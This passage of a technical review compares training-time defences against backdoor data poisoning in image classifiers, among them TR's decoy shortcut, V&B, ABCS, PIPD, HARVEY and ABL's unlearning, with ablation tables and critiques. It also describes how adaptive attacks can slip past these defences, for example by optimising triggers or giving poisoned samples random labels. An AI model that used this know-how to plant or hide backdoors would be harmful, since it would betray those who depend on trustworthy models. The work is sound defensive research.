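These defences benefit from a pretrained model, which can already extract features for the clean task. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* addresses image networks that start from random parameters. Its method, Trapping and Removing (TR), is based on an experiment with two branches. One branch was an ordinary WideResNet-16-1, and the other was a shortcut of two convolutional layers from the image to the final classifier. The two branches shared the classifier, and the prediction was the average of their outputs.

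They trained this network on CIFAR-10 for five epochs under each of five attacks. During these epochs, the shortcut had a higher attack success rate than the main branch but a lower clean accuracy. With BadNets, the patched images formed a tight cluster in the shortcut's features after one epoch, while in the main branch they were scattered, often near their true classes. The researchers also measured the push that poisoned images exerted on each branch's scores. The pushes were equal at the start, but within six epochs the shortcut's was more than 20 times the main branch's for BadNets and more than 1,000 times for SIG. For clean images, the two stayed about equal.

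If ordinary training continues, the main branch also learns the trigger, so TR adds four losses and a rule for weighting the branches. Finally, the defender deletes the shortcut.

### How TR weights the branches

TR predicts with a weighted sum,

P = w_o · P_o + w_h · P_h

where P_o is the prediction of the main branch, P_h is that of the shortcut, and the weights add up to one. The weights depend on entropy, E = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The formula for the shortcut's weight is

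w_h = E(P_h) / (E(P_o) + E(P_h))

so the less certain branch gets more weight. This appears to contradict the paper's summary of the method, in which the weighting sends poisoned samples through the shortcut. Early in training the shortcut is very sure that a patched ship is a "bird", so its entropy and its weight are both low. The main branch then dominates the prediction and gets most of the training signal from the poisoned image.

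The formula is not a misprint. The detailed account of the training in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* agrees with it and acknowledges that poisoned images go mainly through the main branch at first. The purpose of the rule is to let the main branch learn easy clean images that the shortcut has learned first. The weights on poisoned images reverse only later, after the extra losses have pushed the main branch away from the shortcut's answer. The paper gives the numbers for one BadNets image near the end of this process:

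| Branch | Prediction | Probability | Entropy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | target class | 0.99999 | 0.0001 | about 1 |
| Main branch | another wrong class | 1.0000 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 0 |

Both branches make predictions with near-total confidence, and the shortcut gets nearly all the weight only because the main branch predicts a different answer with even higher confidence. So the summary is correct for the late stage of training but not the early stage.

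Tests with other weights suggest that the rule mainly preserves clean accuracy. Against BadNets, swapping the two weights kept the attack success rate at zero and lowered clean accuracy by about one point, to 88.8 per cent. Fixed weights of 0.5 each also stopped the attack but lowered clean accuracy to 82 per cent. A fixed weight of 0.9 for the main branch gave a clean accuracy of 88.7 per cent, but the attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time.

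### What keeps the trigger in the shortcut

Four extra losses are mainly responsible for confining the trigger to the shortcut. After a first epoch of ordinary training, one loss makes the two branches produce different features for the same image, and another makes their predictions differ. A third pushes each branch's features away from the other branch's average features for each class, taken from the previous epoch. The fourth keeps the shortcut's features close to its own earlier averages, so that it retains the trigger once it has learned it.

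The table gives the attack success rate of the main branch on CIFAR-10, in per cent, when the researchers left out one loss at a time. Dynamic is the input-aware attack:

| Losses | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Dynamic | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 0.01 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| No difference in features | 0 | 0 | 82.8 | 65.1 | 73.4 |
| No difference in predictions | 96.8 | 97.7 | 92.0 | 83.2 | 75.8 |
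| No push from the other branch's averages | 99.7 | 0 | 83.6 | 66.7 | 0 |
| No pull to the shortcut's own averages | 0 | 0 | 83.8 | 83.7 | 80.9 |
| None of the four | 99.9 | 98.5 | 92.9 | 85.9 | 76.8 |

The WaNet and Dynamic attacks succeed whenever any one of the losses is left out. Both attacks also add triggers to some training images that keep their true labels. Like cover samples, these images slow the learning of the trigger, so the shortcut needs more epochs to learn it, and the main branch can learn it too during that time.

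With all four losses, TR lowered the average success rate of ten attacks on a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 94.5 to 0.4 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 94.5 to 93.4 per cent. The highest remaining success rate was 1.9 per cent, for WaNet. Training with TR took 1,332 seconds on WideResNet-16-1, compared with 1,052 for ordinary training.

The researchers also designed three attacks against TR. In each, the attacker optimises the trigger on a copy of the network to make the trigger slower to learn, keep it out of the shortcut, or make poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network. The attacks' success rates after the defence were at most 1.9 per cent. As in a similar test of DBD, the optimised triggers lost much of their effect when the defender trained a new network from different random parameters.

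A success rate of exactly zero, however, is suspiciously low, as it was for partial training on CIFAR-10. The defended WideResNet misclassifies about 10 per cent of clean images, so if its errors were spread evenly, about 1 per cent of images from other classes would be classified as the target class even without a trigger. For BadNets and SIG, no triggered images were. The main branch has apparently learned to avoid the target class when the trigger is present, which fits the sample above, where it predicted another wrong class with very high confidence. If so, the trigger is not fully confined to the shortcut. A ship image with the trigger patch might be classified as a frog instead of the target class, bird, and the attack success rate doesn't count such errors. The paper does not report how often the defended network classifies triggered images correctly.

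The target class also accounts for much of the drop in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the target class, aeroplanes, fell from 90.8 to 84.4 per cent, while accuracy on the other nine classes fell by half a point on average. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* explains that the shortcut eventually assigns every image to the target class, and the losses that force the branches to differ then make the main branch less likely to classify real aeroplanes correctly.

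### Discarding a part instead of naming samples

Partial training requires the defender to isolate a fixed number of suspected samples, and its last step raises the loss on all of them, poisoned or not. A defender who discards a component of the network does not have to choose an isolation rate, which helps most when the data are clean. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, TR lowered accuracy only from 91.2 to 90.4 per cent, and DPoE slightly raised accuracy on unpoisoned film reviews. Trap and Replace still loses several points of accuracy because its clean set is small.

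The defender learns less about the data this way. The poisoned samples are still in the training set, so anyone who trains another model on it has to defend that model as well. The result is also harder to check by hand. A person can look through 500 isolated images for a recurring patch, but a discarded shortcut contains only parameters.

The discarded part can still help to find the poisoned samples. The honeypot method already splits the data implicitly, because the main classifier is not trained on texts with a low W. Liu and colleagues split it explicitly after training, by flagging each text whose label gets a probability near 1 from the shallow model but below about 0.2 from the main model. They intend this rule to have high precision and low recall. They use the flagged texts only to choose settings such as β. A good main model's predictions should differ from the labels of the flagged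 texts but match those of a presumed-clean group selected by the opposite rule. The defender can then estimate the attack success rate without knowing the trigger. But if the shallow model has not learned the trigger, the flagged texts will be mostly clean and the estimate will be misleading.

In TR, the shortcut's confidence at the end of training would be a poor score on its own, because by then the shortcut also confidently assigns clean images to the target class. Its confidence early in training, or a comparison of the two branches, would be more informative.

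### Which depth holds the trigger?

The evidence on depth seems to conflict. Tang and colleagues found the trigger easiest to recognise in the lower layers. When they attached their honeypot to any of layers 0 to 3 of RoBERTa, an inserted trigger word succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, but the rate rose when they moved the honeypot to layers 4 to 6. Results were similar for a pretrained VGG16, where two simple patch triggers worked in 9 and 11 per cent of cases with a honeypot after the second convolutional layer. Trap and Replace, however, puts the trigger in the last three layers.

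These results are compatible because information about the trigger is separate from the link between the trigger and the target class. Information about a patch enters at the first layer and is available to all later layers. The link can form in any later part of the network that the labels influence. It forms in the early layers if a small classifier is attached there, and near the output if the layers below are trained for another task. In an ordinary network, it seems to spread over many layers.

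The network's initial parameters also matter. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* plots the features that two versions of ResNet-18 extract from CIFAR-10 images, some of them poisoned with BadNets. The poisoned images lay in a fairly isolated region in the version pretrained on ImageNet, but were mixed with the clean ones in the version with random initial parameters. The paper concludes that defences designed for pretrained language models are less suitable for networks trained from scratch.

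Such plots are weak evidence by themselves because they reduce hundreds of dimensions to two. Huang and colleagues also saw a separate cluster of poisoned images in networks trained with labels. The mixing may therefore be specific to an early stage of training or to the main branch, since the shortcut had separated the patched images after one epoch.

Varying the size of the shortcut provides better evidence. When the researchers fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on data poisoned with BadNets, the attack succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time with a one-block shortcut and about 0.1 per cent of the time with shortcuts of three, six or nine blocks. In the WideResNet trained from scratch, BadNets and Blend also failed with every shortcut tested. But when the shortcut had one or three convolutional blocks instead of the usual two, WaNet succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time and Dynamic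 at least 65 per cent. A single block was apparently too weak to learn these triggers. Three blocks learned them quickly, but the shortcut became so confident that the weighting rule sent the poisoned images to the main branch. The three-block shortcut might still have been good at detecting those images.

Which layers a defender should freeze to rank training samples thus depends on whether the network is pretrained. In a pretrained language model, the evidence favours freezing the lowest layers and training a small classifier directly on top of them. If the pretrained upper layers were kept, the model could still learn the task before the trigger, which is probably why ABL failed on RoBERTa. In an image network trained from scratch, the lowest layers contain nothing useful at first. The successful shortcuts learned their own filters, so freezing early layers at random values could make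 a detector less sensitive to a subtle trigger such as a warp.

In all these experiments, the part that learned the trigger early was also shallow. The honeypot has one transformer layer, and TR's shortcuts for convolutional networks have two or three blocks. Partial training freezes about five layers of ResNet-50 and leaves about 45 trainable layers above them, which is ample depth for learning the clean task. Shortening the trainable part may do more to keep a network from learning the clean task than freezing the layers below it. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same poisoned data.

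## Which scores separate poisoned from clean samples, and does repeating the split help?

To identify poisoned samples, a defender must score each sample and choose a cutoff in the ranking, whichever part of the network they freeze, constrain or discard. Partial training, ABL and DBD all use a loss as the score, and partial training and ABL measure it only once. Some later methods use scores that don't depend on the label. Others add up scores from many epochs, or train on the result of one split and then split again.

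### Three losses, one ranking

Let p be the probability that a network gives to a sample's label. Cross-entropy is −ln p. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the roles of prediction and label in the underlying formula, which then contains the logarithm of zero for every class other than the label. Replacing the zero with a small number ε simplifies the result to

C(1 − p), where C = −ln ε

Symmetric cross-entropy, the loss in DBD, is a weighted sum of the two. With the usual weights for CIFAR-10, it is 0.1 times the cross-entropy plus the reverse cross-entropy. The table sets ε to 10⁻⁴, so that C is 9.21:

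| p | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Symmetric cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.61 | 4.67 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 9.12 | 9.58 |

All three scores fall whenever p rises. For a fixed network, they rank the samples in the same order, so a defender who isolates the lowest tenth gets the same images with any of them.

The choice does matter in training. A sample pushes up the network's raw score for its label with strength 1 − p under cross-entropy and C·p(1 − p) under reverse cross-entropy. At p = 0.5, these are 0.5 and 2.3. At p = 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.09, so a label to which the network gives a very low probability has little effect under reverse cross-entropy. This makes reverse cross-entropy useful for data with wrong labels.

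Zhao and Wressnegger argued in 2025 that reverse cross-entropy separates poisoned from clean samples better than the other two. When they used it in DBD instead of symmetric cross-entropy, the poisoned share of the credible half fell from 11.6 to 6.6 per cent for Blend and from 11.6 to 4.2 per cent for the input-aware attack. DBD always keeps the lower-scoring half, so rescoring the same network could not have changed the split. The improvement must have come from training with a different loss or from chance differences between runs.

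A fixed threshold also means something different for each loss. HARVEY, which Zhao and Wressnegger proposed in the same paper, flags a sample if its reverse cross-entropy is below C/2, which happens exactly when p is above 0.5, whatever the value of C. The paper gives ε as 10⁻⁵ and C/2 as about 4.605, but that ε would make C/2 about 5.76. The mismatch hardly matters, because even if the program combined the two stated values, the cut-off would only move from p = 0.5 to p = 0.6.

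To show the benefit of reverse cross-entropy, the researchers replaced it with each of the other losses and set the threshold to 5.0 for both. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate on CIFAR-10, in per cent, and adds the value of p that each threshold implies:

| Loss and threshold | Flags samples with p above | BadNets | Blend | Input-aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
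| Reverse, C/2 | 0.5 | 93.3 / 0.6 | 93.4 / 0.6 | 93.1 / 0.8 | 93.6 / 1.2 |
| Cross-entropy, 5.0 | 0.007 | 89.9 / 0.2 | 87.8 / 3.0 | 88.4 / 0.6 | 84.1 / 0.1 |
| Symmetric, 5.0 | about 0.5 | 90.9 / 0.2 | 93.0 / 0.6 | 92.8 / 0.7 | 89.8 / 0.3 |

With cross-entropy, the rule marks a sample as poisoned if its label gets a probability above 0.7 per cent, so it discards many clean images and accuracy falls. A cross-entropy threshold of 0.69 would have given the same split as C/2, so this row compares two cut-offs rather than two losses.

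The result for symmetric cross-entropy is harder to explain. Its cut-off is almost the same as HARVEY's, but its accuracy is 2.4 points lower for BadNets and 3.7 points lower for WaNet. A small difference could grow because HARVEY repeats its split many times, but the gap may also be due to chance, since the paper reports only one figure per test.

Zhao and Wressnegger point out that a defender cannot tune a threshold without knowing which samples are poisoned. Reverse cross-entropy helps because it has a fixed range with an obvious midpoint. A defender could get the same benefit by setting the threshold directly at p = 0.5.

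### Entropy ignores the label

Prediction entropy, the measure of uncertainty that TR uses to weight its two branches, can also serve as a score for isolation. Unlike the losses, it does not depend on the label. Here are four images with invented predictions, where any probability not shown is spread evenly over the other nine classes:

| Image | Prediction | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
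| Patched ship labelled "bird", trigger learned | bird, 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| The same image, trigger not learned | ship, 0.98 | 6.11 | 0.14 |
| Clean ship, easy to recognise | ship, 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Clean bird, hard to recognise | all ten classes equal | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The patched ship moves from one end of the cross-entropy ranking to the other once the network learns the trigger. Its entropy is low both before and after. The easy clean ship has equally low entropy, so entropy separates the two only while the network's predictions are more certain for images with the trigger than for ordinary images.

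Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, base a defence on this score. (They are not the group that studied moderate fitting.) Their method, V&B, sacrifices one network, the Victim, to learn the trigger and filter the data for a second network, the Beneficiary:

1. Train the Victim on all images for one epoch. Compute the entropy of each prediction and rescale the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Images below a threshold are suspicious and the rest are credible.
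2. From then on, train the Victim only on suspicious images, and split the data again with the updated Victim. On CIFAR-10, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.2 over three epochs.
3. Train the Beneficiary on the credible images for 100 epochs, updating the Victim and the split every five. A technique called AttentionMix blends the part of each image that most strongly activates the network with the same area of another image. In a poisoned image this part often contains the trigger.
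4. Train the Beneficiary for another 100 epochs on all images. It guesses new labels for the suspicious ones, and V&B subtracts the Victim's predicted probabilities from every label.

The subtraction in the last step weakens labels that the Victim also predicts. If the Beneficiary predicts "bird" for a patched ship and the Victim assigns "bird" a probability of 0.98, the label keeps only 0.02 of its weight. For a clean ship, the Victim will probably predict something other than "ship", so the label "ship" keeps most of its weight.

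The filtering is less accurate than the final results suggest. The researchers added the parts of V&B one by one and measured the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent poison, in per cent:

| Parts in use | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Input-aware | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Filtering | 10.0 | 76.7 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 2.7 |
| Filtering and AttentionMix | 0.4 | 1.4 | 25.2 | 50.0 | 2.1 |
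| Also new labels for suspicious images | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 28.8 | 3.3 |
| Complete method | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Filtering alone left enough poison in the credible part for Blend, WaNet and the input-aware attack to succeed most of the time. The rest of the method compensates for this, so the final success rates are weak evidence of how well entropy separates poisoned from clean samples. Zhu and colleagues do not report precision or recall.

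### Adding up entropy over many epochs

A single reading of entropy is unreliable because a network's predictions fluctuate between epochs. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5 per cent Blend poison and, at different epochs, selected the 40 per cent of images with the highest entropy. Most of these selections contained a lot of poison, though a few contained little. The problem got worse towards the end of training, when most clean images had low entropy too. When the researchers summed each image's entropy over epochs, the selection contained almost no poison and changed little between epochs.

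An example with invented readings, rescaled to between 0 and 1, shows why:

| Image | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched ship labelled "bird" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Clean truck | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

At epoch 40, the truck has lower entropy than the patched ship, so it looks more suspicious. The average still reflects the early epochs, when the network had learned the trigger but not the truck. Averaging also reduces random fluctuations. If the fluctuations were independent across epochs, averaging 40 readings would shrink them by a factor of about six. The real reduction is smaller because the network changes only partly between epochs.

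Their method, Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection (ABCS), uses this average as its score. A coreset is a small part of a data set that trains a model almost as well as the whole. The cumulative entropy of a sample x over T epochs is

CENT(x) = (1/T) Σₜ (Hₜ(x) − minₜ) / (maxₜ − minₜ)

where Hₜ(x) is the entropy of the prediction for x in epoch t, and minₜ and maxₜ are the lowest and highest entropy of any sample in that epoch. The rescaling keeps the early epochs, in which entropy is high everywhere, from dominating the sum.

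Accumulation does not make every score effective. When the researchers accumulated least confidence, which depends only on the probability of the most likely class, the selection still contained many poisoned samples. EL2N, an existing score that measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label, kept the Blend attack's success rate between 2 and 6 per cent but failed against WaNet.

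Even cumulative entropy did not fully exclude WaNet's poisoned images by itself, so ABCS also makes the network less certain about clean images. After ten warm-up epochs, it runs 40 selection epochs, each with three steps:

1. Train on all the data for one epoch.
2. Take the samples with above-average entropy and train on them with softened labels, at a tenth of the learning rate.
3. Measure the entropy of every sample again and add it to the running total.

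With ten classes, the softened label assigns a probability of 0.19 to the original class and 0.09 to each of the others. The high-entropy samples are mostly clean, so this step keeps the network's predictions on them uncertain while its predictions on samples with the trigger stay confident. An extra loss term keeps the parameters close to their previous values. Partial training freezes layers to create a similar imbalance, but ABCS acts on particular samples, so it can hold back the clean task without also making the trigger harder to detect.

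ABCS keeps the samples with the highest cumulative entropy and trains a new model on them. Against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, it kept between 54 and 58 per cent of the data. The selection contained no measurable poison for four attacks, 0.01 per cent for the input-aware attack, about 0.2 per cent for WaNet and the low-frequency attack, and 0.54 per cent for Adaptive Blend. For Adaptive Blend, that is about 150 of the 2,500 poisoned images, which is enough for some attacks to plant a backdoor. Adaptive Blend still succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time.

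ABCS is imprecise at identifying poisoned samples. In the Adaptive Blend test, about 2,350 of the roughly 22,000 images it left out were poisoned, a precision of 11 per cent. Most of the others were clean images that were easy for the network. Leaving them out reduces accuracy only slightly because the model can learn the same things from the remaining images, but a defender who wants a list of poisoned images needs another method.

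An attacker who knows the score can try to raise the entropy of poisoned samples. The researchers tested this by giving some poisoned samples random labels instead of the target label, which makes the trigger a less reliable cue, as cover samples do. When half of the poisoned samples had random labels, the poisoned samples often had higher entropy than clean ones during the first 30 epochs. The input-aware attack then succeeded 30 per cent of the time after ABCS, up from 1 per cent in the standard test. The random labels also weakened the attack, which succeeded only 71 per cent of the time without a defence.

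### Growing a set of clean samples

The Victim in V&B learns from the images it has just flagged, so each split influences the next. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, by Chen and colleagues, repeats the split without retraining the network. The method, PIPD, starts from samples at the two extremes of the loss ranking and leaves the rest undecided.

PIPD first trains a network with ABL's thresholded loss. The 1 per cent of samples with the lowest loss form a poisoned seed and the 20 per cent with the highest loss form a clean seed. From this point on, PIPD ignores the loss and looks at channels, the outputs of individual filters in the network. For each channel it computes

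d = m − (μ + 3σ)

where m is the channel's highest value on the poisoned seed, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on the clean seed. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on the clean seed but reaches 4.0 on a patched ship. Then d is 4.0 − 1.1 = 2.9, and the channel probably responds to the patch.

PIPD picks the channels with the largest d in each layer and adds up their values for every image in the training set. A clustering algorithm then finds the point that best divides these sums into two groups. After each round, PIPD adds the images in the clean group to the clean seed but leaves the poisoned seed unchanged. The next round computes new means and standard deviations from the larger clean seed.

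Using the highest value makes the method tolerant of mistakes in the poisoned seed, because a few poisoned images are enough to make the channels that respond to the trigger stand out. Chen and colleagues tested seeds in which 80 per cent of the supposedly poisoned images were clean. Against five attacks, PIPD still found at least 99.7 per cent of the poisoned images and wrongly isolated at most 0.6 per cent of the clean ones. They did not test a clean seed that contained poisoned images. Such images would raise the mean and standard deviation of the channels that respond to the trigger, and PIPD never removes an image from the clean seed.

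Repetition made a large difference. At a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, the first split wrongly isolated about 30 per cent of the clean images on average, and this share fell with each round. The researchers also trained a model after different numbers of rounds. These are its attack success rates, in per cent:

| Rounds | BadNets | Blend | Trojan | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | 98.7 | 56.2 | 1.7 |
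| 2 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 13.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The first split must also have missed many poisoned images, since wrongly isolating clean ones would not make an attack succeed. After three rounds, further repetition helped little. With eight rounds and a poisoning rate of about 5 per cent, PIPD separated poisoned from clean images perfectly for six of seven attacks. For the seventh, Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass, it found 99.65 per cent of the poisoned images and wrongly isolated 0.42 per cent of the clean ones.

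*FLARE* (2024) also clusters samples by unusual activations, which it collects from all hidden layers of a network.

### Training a model to know only the trigger

HARVEY trains the network again in every round, with the aim of producing a reference model that recognises the trigger and little else:

1. Train an ordinary network on all the data for 20 epochs. Take the half of the samples with the lowest loss as the first suspected part, and discard the network.
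2. Train a new reference model from random parameters for 20 rounds. In each round, train it for ten epochs on the selected suspicious samples with ABL's thresholded loss. Then raise the loss for one epoch on those presumed-clean samples that it still classifies correctly. Score the whole training set, flag every sample whose label gets a probability above 0.5, and use the half of the flagged samples with the lowest loss in the next round.
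3. Score the flagged samples again with the reference model from the first round, and return those with a high loss to the presumed-clean part.
4. Train the final model on the presumed-clean part.

In the second step, the reference model unlearns the clean task. It should give a clean ship's label a low probability while still giving "bird" a high probability for a patched ship. The selection also includes a few samples of every class, so that no class disappears from training. The third step recovers clean images of the target class, which the final reference model can no longer distinguish from poisoned ones. The first-round model still retains enough information about ordinary images to distinguish the two.

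Repeatedly selecting half of the samples concentrates the poison if the first split is reasonably good. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned and the half with the lowest loss contains 4,500 of them. The poisoned share then rises from 10 to 18 per cent. If a network trained on this half also gives most poisoned images a low loss, the next selection of 12,500 images could contain 4,400 poisoned ones, or 35 per cent.

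The table gives HARVEY's results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 55.7 | 100 |
| Trojan | 74.6 | 99.8 |
| Blend | 69.8 | 100 |
| Label-consistent | 60.7 | 99.9 |
| Input-aware | 67.6 | 100 |
| WaNet | 67.4 | 98.5 |
| Average | 66.0 | 99.7 |

At its average recall and precision, HARVEY leaves about 15 of the 5,000 poisoned images in the presumed-clean part and discards about 2,600 of the 45,000 clean images, or nearly 6 per cent. The final models averaged 93.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 for undefended ones, and no attack succeeded more than 1.5 per cent of the time. PIPD wrongly isolated a far smaller share of clean images in its own tests, but nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same data.

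HARVEY worked about as well with the small WideResNet-16-1, where average recall was again 99.7 per cent. D-ST, a defence that scores images by how sensitive a network is to transformations of them, depended much more on the network. Its recall for BadNets was nearly 100 per cent with ResNet-18 but 7 per cent with the small network. Zhao and Wressnegger explain that D-ST needs a network that can learn the clean task, while HARVEY's reference model only has to learn the trigger.

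Unlearning the clean task matters more than the choice of loss. When the researchers left it out, clean accuracy fell to between 81 and 88 per cent, and the success rates of the input-aware attack and WaNet rose to 7 and 8 per cent. They also tried to mislead HARVEY by adding many copies of a single clean image, which a network learns as quickly as a trigger. HARVEY then isolated more clean images in several tests, but no attack succeeded more than 2.6 per cent of the time.

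### When repetition reinforces a mistake

A method that trains on its own split can also make a bad first split worse. If the network learns the trigger slowly, the half with the lowest loss might contain only 2,000 of the 5,000 poisoned images. The poisoned share of that half would then be 8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the whole data set, and the reference model would learn mainly easy clean images. It would also unlearn any poisoned samples in the other half that it had begun to classify as the attacker wants.

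A 2026 result fits this account. Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10, and over five runs the attack's success rate averaged 40 per cent, with a standard deviation of 51 points. A spread this large implies that the attack succeeded almost completely in about two runs and hardly at all in the others. Repeating the split apparently turned moderate differences between the first splits into nearly complete success or failure.

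PIPD is partly protected against this because it starts from only the most extreme samples and never trains on its own splits. But it still needs at least a few poisoned images among the 1 per cent with the lowest loss. If the attacker makes the network learn the trigger late enough to prevent this, the poisoned seed will contain only clean images and PIPD will look for the wrong channels.

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, by Gao, Bai and colleagues, describes a method (ASD) that starts more safely, with ten verified clean images per class, and gradually adds the training samples with the lowest loss. The network learns the clean task first, so both poisoned images and hard clean ones have a high loss. To tell them apart, ASD copies the network, trains only the last three layers of the copy on all the data for one epoch, and measures how far each sample's loss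 falls. The loss drops much faster on poisoned samples than on hard clean ones, so ASD treats the samples with the smallest drop as clean.

This test resembles partial training because nearly all layers of the copy are frozen, but those layers come from a network that has learned the clean task and, if the earlier splits worked, not the trigger. The score is also the change in loss, not its level. A hard bird image and a patched ship image might both start at a loss of 6, and after the extra epoch the bird might still be at 5 while the ship is near zero. Li and Gao could calculate a similar score if their second network started as a copy of the base network, but their base network has already learned the trigger, so the loss on poisoned samples would start low and could not fall much.

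### Where to cut

The methods fix the cut-off in different ways:

| Method | Score | Rule for the suspected part |
|---|---|---|
| ABL | loss | lowest 1 per cent |
| Partial training | loss | one tenth |
| DBD | loss | highest half |
| V&B | entropy | below 0.2 on CIFAR-10 |
| HARVEY | probability of the label | above 0.5 |
| PIPD | channel values | division into two clusters |
| ABCS | cumulative entropy | all but the highest-scoring samples, with the number set during warm-up |

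A fixed share is simple, but it is right only if it matches the poisoning rate. A fixed threshold lets the size of the suspected part vary with the data, but may suit only some data sets. Zhu and colleagues chose their threshold by fitting two bell curves to the entropy values, one for suspicious and one for credible samples. Under BadNets and Blend, the threshold was about 0.2 on CIFAR-10 but about 0.4 on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. They also tested a version of V&B that refits the curves for each data set. It kept the success rate of every attack on CIFAR-10 at or below 2.5 per cent, but clean accuracy under WaNet fell from 94.2 to 91.7 per cent.

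ABCS sets its threshold at the average entropy of the samples that the network classifies correctly during warm-up. It counts the samples above this threshold and later keeps that many. Under the Blend attack, it kept 54 per cent of CIFAR-10, 33 per cent of the traffic signs in GTSRB and 82 per cent of Tiny-ImageNet, so no fixed share would have suited all three. When Zhao and Wressnegger averaged over all samples instead, ABCS kept 49 per cent of Tiny-ImageNet and the final accuracy dropped from 61 to 39 per cent. On a difficult task, a network is uncertain about most images, so including its mistakes sets the threshold too high.

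### When no sample is poisoned

A method with an adaptive cut-off can still flag samples when the data are clean. V&B rescales entropy so that the lowest value is always zero, so some images will fall below its threshold. PIPD always divides the samples into two groups, and Chen and colleagues assume the defender already knows the data contain poison. HARVEY could in principle flag nothing, but it trains the reference model on a set of suspicious samples, and the model will learn at least some of them well enough that HARVEY flags them.

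The cost of these false alarms varies widely. In 2026, Zhao and Wressnegger trained models on unpoisoned data with several defences and measured their accuracy, in per cent:

| Data set | No defence | ABL | DBD | V&B | HARVEY | ABCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6 | 83.4 | 92.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.8 |
| GTSRB | 98.4 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 92.5 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 62.2 | 37.5 | 51.8 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 61.2 |

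The differences in accuracy seem to depend more on what a method does with the isolated samples than on how many it isolates. ABL isolates 1 per cent of the data and loses the most accuracy, while ABCS discards nearly half of CIFAR-10 in the poisoned tests and loses almost no accuracy on clean data. ABL raises the loss on the isolated samples, which makes the model worse at recognising similar images, whereas ABCS and HARVEY leave them out. ABL also loses far more accuracy here than Li and colleagues reported, as it did in the test by Wang and colleagues.

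A defender who runs HARVEY gets a list of suspected samples and a model that works well, whether or not the data contain poison. Looking through the list for a common pattern could reveal a visible patch, but probably not a slight warp.

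## How does isolating samples relate to unlearning the backdoor?

To unlearn a backdoor, a defender needs examples of the behaviour to remove, and isolation provides them. For example, an image of a ship with the trigger patch and the label "bird" contains both the trigger and the label the attacker tied to it. The defender can therefore reverse the training on this image without knowing what the trigger looks like.

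### How ABL removes the backdoor

In ABL, Li and colleagues train a network for 100 epochs. They use the thresholded loss for the first 20, then isolate 1 per cent of the data. For the next 60, they train on the whole training set, including the poisoned samples, to raise clean accuracy. Only the last 20 epochs remove the backdoor. In these, they minimise the same objective as partial training, which is the average loss on the presumed-clean part minus the average loss on the suspected part. The learning rate for these epochs is 0.0001, a thousandth of the initial rate.

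Raising a loss in this way is called gradient ascent: training computes the usual update and reverses its sign. The difficulty is that cross-entropy, −ln p, has no upper bound, so the objective can always fall further. In this invented example, p is the probability that the network gives to the label "bird" on the suspected images:

| State of the network | Average clean loss | p on suspects | Loss on suspects | Objective |
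|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Trigger no longer works | 0.30 | 0.01 | 4.61 | −4.31 |
| After further ascent | 1.50 | 0.000001 | 13.82 | −12.32 |

The network in the second row has lost the backdoor and still works well. The network in the third row has become much worse at ordinary images, but its objective is lower, so training moves towards it. The gradient on the network's raw score for the label makes this more likely. The size of this gradient is 1 − p, which shrinks in ordinary training as the network learns a sample. In gradient ascent, it grows from 0.01 to 0.99 between the first two rows and then stays close to 1.

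The defender therefore has to stop at the right moment without being able to measure the attack success rate. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for ordinary images that a model should forget. They applied ascent to a small network trained on CIFAR-10, using many settings, and compared the results with networks retrained without those images. Most runs either changed the network very little or damaged it. Some runs seemed to forget ten randomly chosen images without damage, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time, which the researchers could identify only by comparing the results with the retrained networks.

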